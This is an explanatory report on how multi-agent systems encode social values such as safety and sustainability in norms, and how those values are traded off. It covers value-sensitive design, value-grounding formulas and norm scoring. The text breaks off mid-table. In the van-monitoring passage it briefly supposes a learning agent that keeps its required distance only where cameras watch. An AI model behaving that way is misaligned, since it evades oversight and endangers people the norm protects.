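# Social values in the norms of multi-agent systems: how sustainability, safety and other values are encoded and traded off

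## Agents, norms and value-sensitive design

A normative multi-agent system is a group of agents, usually computer programs acting for people or organisations, that share an environment and operate under explicit rules, called norms, about what each agent must, may or must not do. Examples of norms are a city's speed limit for driverless taxis and an online marketplace's rule that a seller must ship the goods once the buyer has paid. People who write norms usually want them to promote social values, which are general standards such as road safety or clean air, as well as to keep order. Researchers who work on values in these systems study how a designer can link a norm to the values it should serve, and which norm to choose when a rule that helps one value harms another.

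### Agents and the people behind them

An agent chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal but does not control the rest of its surroundings. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which controls its speed and steering but not the weather, the pedestrians or the other vehicles, so it has to plan around what they might do. A multi-agent system is any setting, physical or digital, in which several agents pursue their goals side by side. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts both people and programs as agents.

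Most agents of practical interest act for a person or organisation. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra et al., 2013) calls this party the principal and compares the agent to an accountant who prepares a government filing for a business owner. The owner answers for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. Likewise, the rules of a virtual marketplace bind the buyers and sellers whom the programs represent. "Agent" can therefore conveniently mean either a program or a person together with the program that acts for them. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri et al., 2020) uses "sociotechnical system" to mean people, organisations, agents and resources such as databases and sensors, together with the norms that regulate their dealings.

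This report uses an invented example throughout, in which several companies run self-driving delivery vans on the same motorway. A van that follows another closely meets less air resistance and so burns less fuel, but it has less time to brake. A road authority has to set the minimum gap between vans. Each van is an agent, the company that runs it is its principal, and the authority's rule is a norm. Shortening the minimum gap favours sustainability over safety.

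### The parts of a norm

A norm obliges, permits or forbids something in stated conditions. For use in a program it needs a more exact form, and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) gives a common one, a tuple of four items:

(condition; obligation or prohibition; deadline; sanction)

The norm takes effect only when its condition holds. The agent must then bring about the obligatory state of affairs before the deadline, or avoid the forbidden one until the deadline. If it fails, the sanction follows. For the vans, the condition is that a van is on the motorway behind another van, the prohibition covers any gap below the minimum, the deadline is when the van leaves the motorway, and the sanction is a fine for the company.

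Other notations divide norms into slightly different parts. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists separate conditions for the activation and expiry of a norm, and allows rewards as well as punishments. It also includes permissions, which the four-part form leaves out. Nobody can violate a permission, so it needs no sanction, but it can be an important exception. For example, the authority might forbid short gaps in general but permit them while a van is merging.

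How much a multi-agent system relies on permissions depends on its default for actions that no norm mentions. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) describes two possible defaults. Under a permissive default, an agent may do anything that no norm forbids. Under a restrictive default, it may do only what some norm permits or requires, so a van would need a permission for each manoeuvre.

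*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) defines a sanction as a negative or positive reaction to a violation or to compliance, so the term covers rewards, such as a toll discount for vans that keep their distance, as well as fines. A sanction can also be a further norm. In an example from *Governing Governance* (2017), a train passenger ought to pay for a ticket before boarding, and a second norm obliges a passenger who boards without one to pay a fine.

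### Unbreakable norms and sanctions

A designer can secure compliance through regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or through enforcement, which leaves the agent able to violate the norm but attaches consequences to doing so. Noriega and colleagues, who call enforcement "regulation", credit the distinction to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot and illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can refuse to let an account go below zero, but no software can stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, so the bank has to rely on a rule for that.

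Enforcing a norm takes more steps than making it impossible to break. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide enforcement into monitoring what agents do, deciding whether it breaks a norm, and applying the sanction. A roadside speed camera that issues fines does all three for one norm. The road authority could approve only vans whose software will not let the gap fall below the minimum, or it could let companies program their vans as they like and fine the ones its cameras catch.

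Regimentation has drawbacks even when safety is at stake. It assumes that somebody can build the barrier, which is often false outside a computer. It also leaves no room for cases in which an agent ought to break the rule. *Governing Governance* mentions a driver who has to exceed the speed limit in an emergency, and Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi speeding with a passenger who needs urgent medical care. A van with an unbreakable minimum gap could not close up to let an ambulance through. Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that in digital settings, where constraining people is much easier than on a street, designers may replace norms with constraints merely because they can, and may thus take away some of people's basic rights.

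Sanctions are also hard to set at the right level. Companies will treat a trivial fine as a running cost, while an excessive sanction damages the activity the norm was meant to help. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of the death penalty for walking on the grass. They also argue that deliberate violations should not all receive the same response. A taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time should pay the fine, but the taxi with the sick passenger should have its fine waived. Activists who post banned images to get the ban changed should be penalised, but the institution should also log their protest as a signal that the norm may need reform. A car that speeds to show off its owner's wealth should be penalised without its violation counting towards reform. The proposal rests on examples and analysis because the researchers judged that they would learn little more from a toy implementation.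 It does establish that a violation can carry information about the norm, and that this information is lost under regimentation.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, gives the most widely used definition of a value in technology design. It broadly defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values many agent researchers borrow, is more specific. According to Schwartz (2022), people use values as standards for judging actions, policies and events, they rank values by importance, and almost any action bears on more than one value. An agent's value system, in this sense, is a set of values together with their order or weights. An action promotes a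 value if it makes things better by that standard and demotes it if it makes them worse.

Goals differ from values mainly in how long they last. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), a simulation study of agents that explain their decisions, treats goals as time-bound and values as stable across contexts. A van completes a goal when it delivers a parcel, but safety still matters on every later journey. The literature does not draw this distinction consistently. Schwartz describes values as desirable goals. Sifakis classes collision avoidance as an "invariant" goal, which an agent must maintain at all times and never completes, but also lists safety among the things that a car's value system weighs against comfort and efficiency. "Safety" can therefore mean a fixed requirement in one part of a design and a matter of degree in another, so a designer has to decide which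 is meant.

A preference is narrower than a value. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), which tests how web-browsing agents handle both, treats a preference as specific to a task and says it translates directly into a choice on the screen, such as selecting the vegan option. A value like frugality does not specify what the agent should click.

Norms are also concrete, but they are binding. *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* (2020) describes values as abstract ideals that hold across contexts and norms as concrete rules that depend on context. On the motorway, safety is a value, delivering a parcel before noon is a goal, a company's liking for the coast road over the inland one is a preference, and the minimum gap between vehicles is a norm.

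Sileno and Zurek restate the difference between a norm and a value in computational terms. An agent either complies with a norm that applies to it or violates it. It can promote a value slightly, greatly or not at all. They therefore model norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. Let s be the situation, a an action, and v(s, a) the degree to which that action promotes a given value in that situation. The agent's choice is then

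a*(s) = the action a with the highest v(s, a), among the actions that the norms accept in s

If the norms allow no action, the agent faces an unresolved norm conflict. Otherwise, the norms determine which actions are allowed, and the agent chooses among them according to the value. For example, a van whose only objective is to save fuel will drive at exactly the minimum gap whenever it can, because every extra metre of gap increases fuel use. The minimum the authority sets therefore determines how safe the road is.

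Sileno and Zurek acknowledge that a programmer can convert one form into the other, for instance by turning a norm into a penalty to minimise or a value into a threshold to reach. More importantly, they observe that norms may rule out actions of high value, or may fail to promote the values they exist for. Somebody then has to evaluate the norms themselves, which the agent's own calculation cannot do because it takes them as given.

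### Value-sensitive design

To evaluate a norm by its values, designers must know which values are at stake and for whom. The best-known method for finding out is value-sensitive design, which comes from the neighbouring field of human-computer interaction. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have developed it since the mid-1990s. They ask designers to account for human values throughout the design process. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) presents values as a design criterion on a par with reliability, efficiency and correctness.

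Value-sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In conceptual investigations, designers work out who is affected, which values are involved and what each value means. In empirical investigations, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In technical investigations, they examine which values an existing system supports or build a system that supports chosen ones. Designers are supposed to move back and forth among the three, and an early web browser project described by Friedman and colleagues shows why.

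The value in that project was informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise returning visitors. The team first defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then applied these criteria to five years of changes in the two leading browsers, starting in 1995. By 1999 both browsers gave users more information about cookies than before, but they still accepted every cookie by default and gave no information about the likely harms and benefits of accepting one. The team then redesigned an open-source browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. Evaluations during that work showed that people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and click without thinking, a problem the original analysis had missed. The team therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to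 their definition of informed consent.

The same paper also describes a notification service for office colleagues, designed by Ludwin Fuchs. The service was built so that one person's desire for privacy overrode the others' wish to know what that person was doing. In multi-agent systems terms, this is a regimented norm based on a ranking of values.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value-sensitive design also has designers consider both direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who do not but are still affected by its use. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers often built around the needs of doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

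The researchers also ran their own experiment on whether a live video view of a plaza could stand in for an office window. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the people crossing the plaza, whose images appeared on the screen without their knowledge, were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men expressed concern about the invasion of privacy, whether the images were to appear nearby or in Tokyo, which a study of the office workers alone would have missed.

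*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) notes that, in theory, everyone on Earth could be an indirect stakeholder in some system. Friedman and colleagues offer only a rule of thumb for narrowing the group, which is to give priority to people whom the system affects strongly, or to large groups whom it affects somewhat. For the vans, the delivery companies are direct stakeholders, while other motorists and residents who breathe the exhaust are indirect ones. Friedman and colleagues define sustainability as sustaining ecosystems so that they meet present needs without compromising future generations, which adds stakeholders who cannot be interviewed.

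Designers still use value-sensitive design, now for agents built on large language models. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer. Values came up with the conditions users set for a task more often than the overall frequency of those conditions would predict. These conditions, such as what the task could cost, which files the agent could reach and when it had to ask, resemble norms that a principal imposes on an agent. The value at stake was met in 67.7% of posts that reported how well the agent did the task, but in 10.7% of those that reported exposure to risk. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked them on 400 posts that they had also used to develop the categories, so the error rate across the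 whole set is unknown. Reddit users are also not very representative of the public.

### From design to agent research

Friedman presented these ideas to agent researchers in May 2013, in an invited talk at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) in Saint Paul, Minnesota. In the talk's abstract, *Agents of Value*, Friedman wrote that agents act on behalf of others, and that to do so effectively and ethically they must account in some meaningful way for what those others consider important in life. Otherwise, Friedman argued, the technology would undermine the values people care about. Friedman planned to discuss where tensions between values arise in multi-agent systems, and recommended methods from value-sensitive design: analyses of direct and indirect stakeholders, written scenarios about a technology's effects on values, and a set of prompts called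 Envisioning Cards.

These exercises can show a design team that the residents beside the motorway care about clean air, but they do not produce a minimum gap, and a program cannot check a van's behaviour against a scenario. Agent researchers had to supply rules that a program could check, and ways to measure values. Seven years after the talk, Murukannaiah and colleagues found that work on ethics in multi-agent systems still mostly analysed stakeholders' values to specify a single agent. They proposed specifying the whole system instead, by eliciting the goals and value preferences of all stakeholders, including those who make no decisions in it, and deriving from these the norms that govern every agent.

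## From an abstract value to something a system can measure

A person can say "sustainability" and be understood, but a van's software needs a quantity, such as litres of fuel per kilometre. Grounding a value means defining it for one setting as a goal or measure that a program can check. The choice matters because every later comparison between norms uses the measure in place of the value.

### Schwartz's theory as agent researchers use it

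Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* lists ten values that people in all cultures recognise, each with its own motivating goal: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Safety falls under security, and sustainability falls under universalism, which covers the protection of nature as well as the welfare of all people.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar motives side by side and conflicting ones far apart. Samples from 67 nations support this structure. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the list had missed, but these fit under the existing ten. Security sits opposite self-direction and stimulation on the circle, not opposite universalism. The clash between safety and sustainability on the motorway comes from air resistance and braking distance, so a designer could not have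 predicted it from the theory.

Agent researchers mainly take from Schwartz the relation between values and goals. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) treat a value as general and unchanging, with a concrete goal in each setting. Equality, for example, can mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and sharing the chores evenly at home. Schwartz also traces values to basic human needs, such as survival and coordination with others, but Montes and Sierra build on the goals. A program can check whether a system has reached a goal, and software agents have no real survival needs.

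Schwartz's surveys are good evidence about which values people hold and how those values relate, but they don't help a system's designer decide whether equality at home is a matter of chores, money or free time.

### Writing a value as a function

Montes and Sierra express the goal as a function that gives each state of the system a score from −1, where the state strongly opposes the value, to +1, where it strongly promotes it. Their example is a simulated society of 200 agents who pay taxes into a common fund, ten of whom try to evade payment. They ground equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same wealth) to 1 (extreme inequality):

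equality score = 1 − 2 × Gini index

A Gini index of 0.3 therefore gives a score of 0.4. They take fairness to mean that evaders should be punished, and ground it in where the evaders end up:

fairness score = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1

If eight of the ten evaders are in the poorest fifth, the score is 0.6. With such functions, researchers can judge norms by the states they lead to. But an evader who becomes poor without ever being caught still raises the fairness score. The formula also leaves out how honest taxpayers in the poorest fifth fare, although they make up at least 30 of its 40 agents.

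The choice of units can also change the result. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) defines a "grounding function" as a list of measures, one for each value. Its example is a driver choosing between two routes. Efficiency is measured by travel time and sustainability by fuel use, both written as negative numbers because less is better. The driver counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. The last column below shows the effect of recording fuel in a unit twice as large, which halves the fuel figures.

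| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, original units | Total, larger fuel unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −4.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −4.8 |

Changing the units makes the city centre win instead of the highway, although the roads and the driver's weights stay the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore warn that such totals need careful interpretation. Calling one value "twice as important" as another has a definite meaning only once the units are fixed.

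### Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies

A formula on its own gives no record of how the designer got from the word to the number. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, keep that record by representing each value as a taxonomy, a graph in which general concepts branch into more specific ones. They write it as

V = (N, E, I)

where N is the set of nodes, E the set of links from general concepts to more specific ones, and I the importance of each node, which in their example runs from −1 to 1. Some nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties, meaning conditions that a program can test, and these may appear only at the ends of branches. The importance of a parent node has to be consistent with that of its children, and Osman and d'Inverno suggest taking the average.

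The running example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they wanted to avoid members who asked for help and never offered it. That definition did not suit a community supporting older people, who mostly ask for help and are not expected to volunteer, so fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy includes both meanings under "fairness", and each community assigns zero importance to the properties it considers irrelevant.

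To score a community's behaviour, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the importance of each property by the degree to which the community satisfies it, add the results and divide by the number of properties. In their example, a community gives proportionate requests for help an importance of 1 and satisfies that property to degree 0.5. It gives an even workload an importance of 0.5 and satisfies it to degree 0.9. Its alignment with fairness is then

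(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

The formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance, so a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. Scores are therefore not directly comparable between communities with different importance figures.

Osman and d'Inverno also describe how a property could go wrong. If the app at first compared a member's requests with the number of times others had chosen that member to help, someone who volunteered constantly but was never picked would be unable to ask for anything. The remedy is to add a property that counts offers of help rather than the times a member is chosen.

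The paper contains another error of this kind, apparently by accident. Its printed formula counts give and take as balanced when requests divided by offers is greater than 1, and the satisfaction score rises with that ratio, so an app using it would rate members who request the most relative to what they offer as the fairest. The surrounding text makes clear that the opposite was meant, and a companion paper, Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, has a sensible version in which a member's requests may not exceed 125% of the help that member has given. The error is easy to find because the taxonomy makes the designer write the property down; a reader could not check for it in a system that only attached the label "fairness" to its norms.

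### When a norm embodies a value

Even with a good measure, a designer may fail to build the value into the system. In *Embedding Values in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2020) distinguishes the values designers intend, the values a system embodies and the values people see realised when it is in use. A designer's intentions are not enough to show that a system embodies a value, because the design can fail. Results are also unreliable evidence, because a single accident in very unusual conditions does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

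On van de Poel's account, a thing embodies a value if it was designed for that value and, when properly used, serves it because of that design. A sea dike, for example, embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even though its designers had well-being in mind.

Van de Poel applies the same test to norms built into software, which he calls technical norms. People follow laws and customs partly because others expect them to. Software agents do not respond to social expectations, so a programmer has to translate a social rule into code before it can govern them. A technical norm embodies a value if humans designed it for that value and carrying it out serves the value. A system can embody a value even when some of its parts do not, as long as it serves the value because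 of the parts designed to do so.

Researchers have mostly tried to build values into the agents, but van de Poel argues that it may sometimes be better to build them into the norms, because norms regulate how the agents behave. Agents that learn can also drift away from the values their designers gave them, which he calls "disembodying" a value. For example, a van might learn where the roadside cameras are and keep its distance only there. Van de Poel suggests making some technical norms impossible for the system to alter and having people monitor and redesign the system.

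Van de Poel himself raises a case that challenges the requirement of intention, a recommender system that regularly traps users in filter bubbles although its designers never meant it to. By his definition, the system does not embody disrespect or untruth. But without the requirement, the bread knife would embody killing, and almost every object would embody every use somebody could find for it. He answers that once a harm becomes systematic, designers have a duty to redesign the system, and that until they do, the system fails to embody the opposite, positive value. This is a reasonable account of responsibility, but it allows a system to do a great deal of harm without embodying any bad values.

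The definition also depends on grounding, because nobody can tell whether a norm serves sustainability without first deciding what would count as evidence.

### Eleven heuristics for online institutions

Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *Design heuristics for ethical online institutions*, offer a procedure for making that decision and building the result into a system. An online institution, in their sense, is a system in which people and programs interact only through online messages, and in which an action has an effect only if it complies with the rules. Their eleven heuristics, in simplified form, are:

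1. Work in repeated rounds.
2. Give every direct stakeholder (the owner, the engineer and the users) a say at some stage.
3. Let the assessment of values drive the rounds, so that stakeholders consider early how they would recognise success.
4. Choose values to suit the application, the stakeholder and the part of the design in question.
5. Start from each stakeholder's ultimate goal, attach values to it, and check the list for gaps against three broad categories: technical quality, attention to people's needs, and responsibility for wider effects.
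6. Interpret each value through the means and ends most typical of it in that setting.
7. Find observable features of those means and ends, and ask stakeholders for their priorities and for the level that would satisfy them.
8. Translate the interpretation into parts of the system, such as norms, new things that users can do, or information that might influence them.
9. Convert the observations into a score on an ordered scale of satisfaction.
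10. Combine the scores for several values into one.
11. If the result is unsatisfactory, go back through the steps until the stakeholders are satisfied.

The sixth to ninth heuristics ground abstract values in things a system can measure. Noriega and colleagues illustrate them with Easyrider, an invented service for selling train tickets. Passengers value flexibility, which the designers interpret as the ability to buy a ticket at the last minute. They represent it with a norm that allows purchases and returns until five minutes before departure, and with ticket machines at stations. The observable feature is the number of tickets sold close to departure, and the threshold is met when these exceed 10% of sales.

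The railway company also wants to support the United Nations' sustainable development goals by getting more people to travel by train. The designers represent this value as banners and messages, and measure it by whether passengers and travel agencies become more aware of the benefits of trains. An advertising campaign could meet that target without reducing the number of cars on the road. The flexibility target has a similar weakness, since the company could reach it by making early booking harder.

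In the eleventh heuristic, Noriega and colleagues note that stakeholders who are unhappy with the overall result can usually reach a compromise by changing how they combine the scores, simplifying the measurements or relaxing the thresholds. This carries a related risk, because each of these changes can raise the score without changing how the system behaves. The procedure also lets direct stakeholders make the decisions, so indirect stakeholders have no vote on what the values mean. The heuristics are a work in progress, and a toy example cannot show whether they lead to better systems.

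Other researchers are automating parts of this work. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) write human values as goals, turn the goals into requirements, and use software to check whether the requirements are well formed and whether they conflict. They demonstrate the method on a network of medical body sensors. Such checks can catch contradictions between requirements, but consistent requirements may still rest on a poor measure.

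### Sustainability and safety on the motorway

Whether a norm appears sustainable can depend on the measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the road authority halves the minimum gap to make the delivery vans more sustainable, and each van's fuel use falls from 10 to 9 litres per 100 km. Deliveries become cheaper, customers order more, and the total distance the vans drive rises from 100,000 to 120,000 km a day. Fuel use per kilometre falls by 10%, but total fuel use rises from 10,000 to 10,800 litres a day. The same happens whenever the increase in distance outweighs the saving per kilometre.

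| Measure of sustainability | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel per 100 km | 10 litres | 9 litres | 10% better |
| Total fuel per day | 10,000 litres | 10,800 litres | 8% worse |
| Air quality beside the road | – | – | Depends on where and when the extra vans run |

The shorter gap embodies sustainability in van de Poel's sense by the first measure, because the authority designed it to promote that value and it does so. It does not by the second measure, because carbon emissions rise with total fuel use. The third measure can differ from both. For example, if the companies switched to electric vans, the air beside the motorway would improve even if a distant coal plant supplied the power.

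Safety has the same problem. Suppose the authority doubles the gap instead, and measures safety by the number of crashes among vans on the motorway. Crashes fall, but the road carries fewer vans an hour, so the companies send some through nearby towns, where they injure pedestrians. The measure improves even though more people get hurt, because it leaves out the pedestrians, whose safety also matters.

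The obvious fix is to count injured pedestrians as well, and a taxonomy can include both properties under "safety". One practical difficulty is that serious injuries may be so rare that a year of data would be too little to tell whether a norm had changed how often they happen, whereas a van can record its fuel use on every trip. Designers are therefore likely to prefer the measure that is easy to collect, even when it is further from what people care about.

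Software that optimises a measure makes the measure's faults worse. A van programmed to save fuel, for example, will follow the van in front at exactly the minimum gap. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) propose goals that an agent can meet to a degree, each with a threshold at which the agent is satisfied. A van with a threshold of 9 litres per 100 km would have no reason to move closer to the van in front to reach 8.9. Such thresholds limit the damage from a poor measure but do not correct the measure.

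Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to avoid handwritten measures, which they consider prone to misspecification. In their method, experts compare pairs of options, such as two trips, and say which serves a given value better. An algorithm then fits a function that reproduces those judgements. The method assumes that people broadly agree on what the value means in that setting, but the two uHelp communities did not. The learned measure also depends on what the experts see. If they compared only records of motorway trips, a measure of safety learned from their judgements would leave out the pedestrians too.

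### Who answers for the meaning

Many agent researchers respond to these problems by leaving the meaning of values to people. In Montes and Sierra's approach, the designer, rather than the agents, decides what equality requires. Montes and colleagues let the agents choose their own norms, but still want humans to have "complete control over the meaning of values". Van de Poel's account also supports this, since he holds that artificial agents have no intentions and so cannot embed values in anything.

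This makes the people who define a measure responsible for its faults. A company could not excuse the injuries to pedestrians by saying that its vans had optimised safety as defined. But people can control a definition without foreseeing its effects, and agents that use a poor definition to choose norms will choose poor ones.

"People" also covers groups with very different amounts of influence. Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to agree on the general concepts and engineers to write the properties, which leaves the most consequential choice to the engineers. In their companion paper, they say that laypeople cannot be expected to specify every detail of a taxonomy but can approve or reject parts of one that an AI system has drafted. For example, the residents beside the motorway may be unable to write a formula for air quality, but they can easily reject fuel per kilometre as a measure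 of what they meant by clean air.

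## Norms judged by the actions they regulate

If driving too close to another vehicle is bad for safety, then banning it promotes safety and permitting it demotes safety. A designer can work this out without observing or simulating traffic, but someone must first judge how the action affects safety. Researchers record such judgements as plus and minus signs or as numbers.

### Plus and minus signs

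A transition system is a map of the situations a group of agents can be in, with arrows for the moves between them. Each move is a joint action, which combines one action from every agent, such as "the first van brakes while the second keeps its speed". Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon added values to these maps by marking each arrow with a plus for each value the move promotes, a minus for each value it demotes, and an equals sign for the rest.

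Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Arguments as a new perspective on character motive in stories*, label Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper in this way. The ant works all summer to store food while the grasshopper plays. In winter the grasshopper begs for food, the ant refuses, and the grasshopper dies. The main arrows in the story have these labels:

| Joint action | Plus | Minus |
|---|---|---|
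| Grasshopper plays, ant works | Grasshopper's pleasure | Ant's pleasure |
| Grasshopper begs, ant gives | Grasshopper's life; generosity | Grasshopper's self-esteem; ant's wealth |
| Grasshopper begs, ant refuses | Justice | Grasshopper's self-esteem and life |

A label can describe the action itself as well as its result. In another of their examples, Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. They get fish whichever of them goes, but the trip promotes pleasure only if Tom goes.

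Each plus gives an agent a reason to take part in the move, and each minus a reason not to. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms*, derives norms from such reasons, using a version of the fable with only two values, life and pleasure, for each animal. A summer's work there provides enough food for the winter and for a feast at the end of it. In summer, an agent has four reasons to weigh:

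- Playing gives pleasure now.
- Playing puts the agent's own life at risk.
- Working costs pleasure now.
- Working makes the later feast possible.

An agent that plays survives only if the other agent works and then shares the food instead of feasting. Most agents that value life over pleasure will therefore work, and the community has grounds for a norm that forbids play.

That norm needs enforcement. Bench-Capon cites simulations in which norms collapsed unless agents punished both violators and those who failed to punish them. The obvious punishment is to let the idler go hungry, so a second norm forbids giving food. The two original values do not justify this norm, because an ant that refuses food is ranking its own feast above the grasshopper's life, which looks selfish. Bench-Capon therefore adds justice as a value that refusal promotes, and ranks it above the grasshopper's life. If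 mercy is then added as a value that giving promotes, and ranked above justice, the ant must meet the first request for food but refuse a second. The map then has to record who has begged before.

The norms thus depend heavily on which labels the designer chooses. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, point out that the grasshopper's singing may have entertained the ant. If so, the food is payment for a service, and giving it should be labelled as promoting justice. Bex and colleagues accept that labels reflect a culture rather than an objective truth. They note that among the Ache of South America, working for food does not make it one's own. The animals' store would be communal there, and trouble would arise only if neither of them worked.

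### Scores for performing and skipping an action

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) uses numbers to represent how much an action promotes a value, since plus and minus signs cannot express degree. It gives a formula that turns an action's scores into a score for the norm that regulates it. The method is for a policymaker who has a list of candidate norms and knows how the society ranks its values. Each candidate norm obliges, permits or prohibits one action under a stated condition, with no deadline or sanction.

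For each value, one function scores performing the action and another scores skipping it. Both run from −1, for the most blameworthy, to 1, for the most praiseworthy, and they must satisfy

perform score × skip score ≤ 0

Performing an action and skipping it therefore cannot both be praiseworthy, or both be blameworthy. The two scores can be opposites, as with stopping at a red light, which is good to do and bad to skip, but they need not be. Picking up a stranger's litter may be good to do without being bad to skip.

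Their worked example is a game in which agents walk from one point to another and find litter in the way. An agent can carry the litter to a bin or kick it aside. The relevant values are civility and timeliness, and the researchers chose these scores to illustrate the method:

| Action | Civility: perform | Civility: skip | Timeliness: perform | Timeliness: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up litter in one's way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
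| Clean up all litter in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Leaving the litter scores 0 for civility because the litter does not belong to the agent. Kicking it scores −1 because doing so could spill rubbish, block someone else's path or hurt them.

### From actions to norms

The degree to which a norm promotes a value depends only on these two scores and on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits the action:

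obligation = (perform score − skip score) / 2

permission = ε × (perform score − skip score) / 2

prohibition = −(perform score − skip score) / 2

Dividing by two keeps the result between −1 and 1. The policymaker sets ε, a number from 0 to 1, to decide how much a permission counts relative to an obligation. At 0, permissions are ignored, and at 1 they count as much as obligations. Serramia and colleagues offer this as one of many formulas that would meet their basic requirements. One requirement is that if obliging an action promotes a value, then permitting it must not demote that value, and prohibiting it must not promote it.

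For the obligation to clean up litter in one's way, the formula gives

civility: (0.8 − 0) / 2 = 0.4

timeliness: (−0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.5

To combine the two, the researchers convert the ranking of values into weights. The lowest value gets a weight of 1, and each higher value gets 1 plus the weights of all those below it. Civility ranks above timeliness here, so it has a weight of 2. With ε set to 1, the three candidate norms score as follows:

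| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total (2 × civility + timeliness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in one's way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean up all litter in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The policymaker can adopt only one of these norms, because the permission to kick is incompatible with both obligations and the wider obligation makes the narrower one redundant. The policymaker therefore chooses the obligation to clean up litter in one's way. With a longer list, optimisation software would search for the compatible set of norms with the highest total.

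The result depends on the list of candidates as well as on their scores. A ban on kicking litter would score 1 for civility and −1 for timeliness, for a total of 1, above the winning norm's 0.3. But the ban was not on the list, and the method has no step for proposing norms that the policymaker has overlooked.

The choice of norm also depends on the weights given to the values. The ranking establishes only that civility counts for more than timeliness, not twice as much, and Serramia and colleagues say that no single way of converting a ranking into weights is correct. The same norm remains the best choice as long as civility has between 1.25 and 5 times the weight of timeliness. Above 5, the obligation to clean up all litter in sight is best. Between 1 and 1.25, all three candidates have negative totals, so the best choice is to adopt none.

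A permission can never be the outright winner when the obligation and prohibition of the same action are also candidates. If obliging an action gives a total of T, permitting it scores ε × T and prohibiting it scores −T. When T is positive, the permission can at best tie with the obligation, and when T is negative, the prohibition beats both. Yet the ethical tradition that Serramia and colleagues build on reserves obligations for actions that are good to perform and bad to skip, and matches permissions to actions that are good to perform. In terms of civility, cleaning up litter is good to perform but not bad to skip, so a permission would be enough. The formula nevertheless scores the obligation higher, unless ε is exactly 1, when the two norms tie. A policymaker who wants to keep good deeds voluntary therefore has to exclude the obligation from the candidate norms.

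### An illustration with survey data

Serramia and colleagues also applied the method to real survey answers from the 2017 European Values Study. They considered two values, religion and permissiveness, and two actions, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce when it is justified. The candidate norms permitted or prohibited each action. They left out obligations because requiring either action would have been absurd.

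The weight of religion in each country was the share of respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the weight of permissiveness was the share who did not. The scores for the actions came from answers about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified, converted to a scale from −1 to 1. The first group's answers gave the scores for religion, and the second group's gave those for permissiveness. Skipping an action was assumed to have the opposite score to performing it, and ε was set to 1.

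| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
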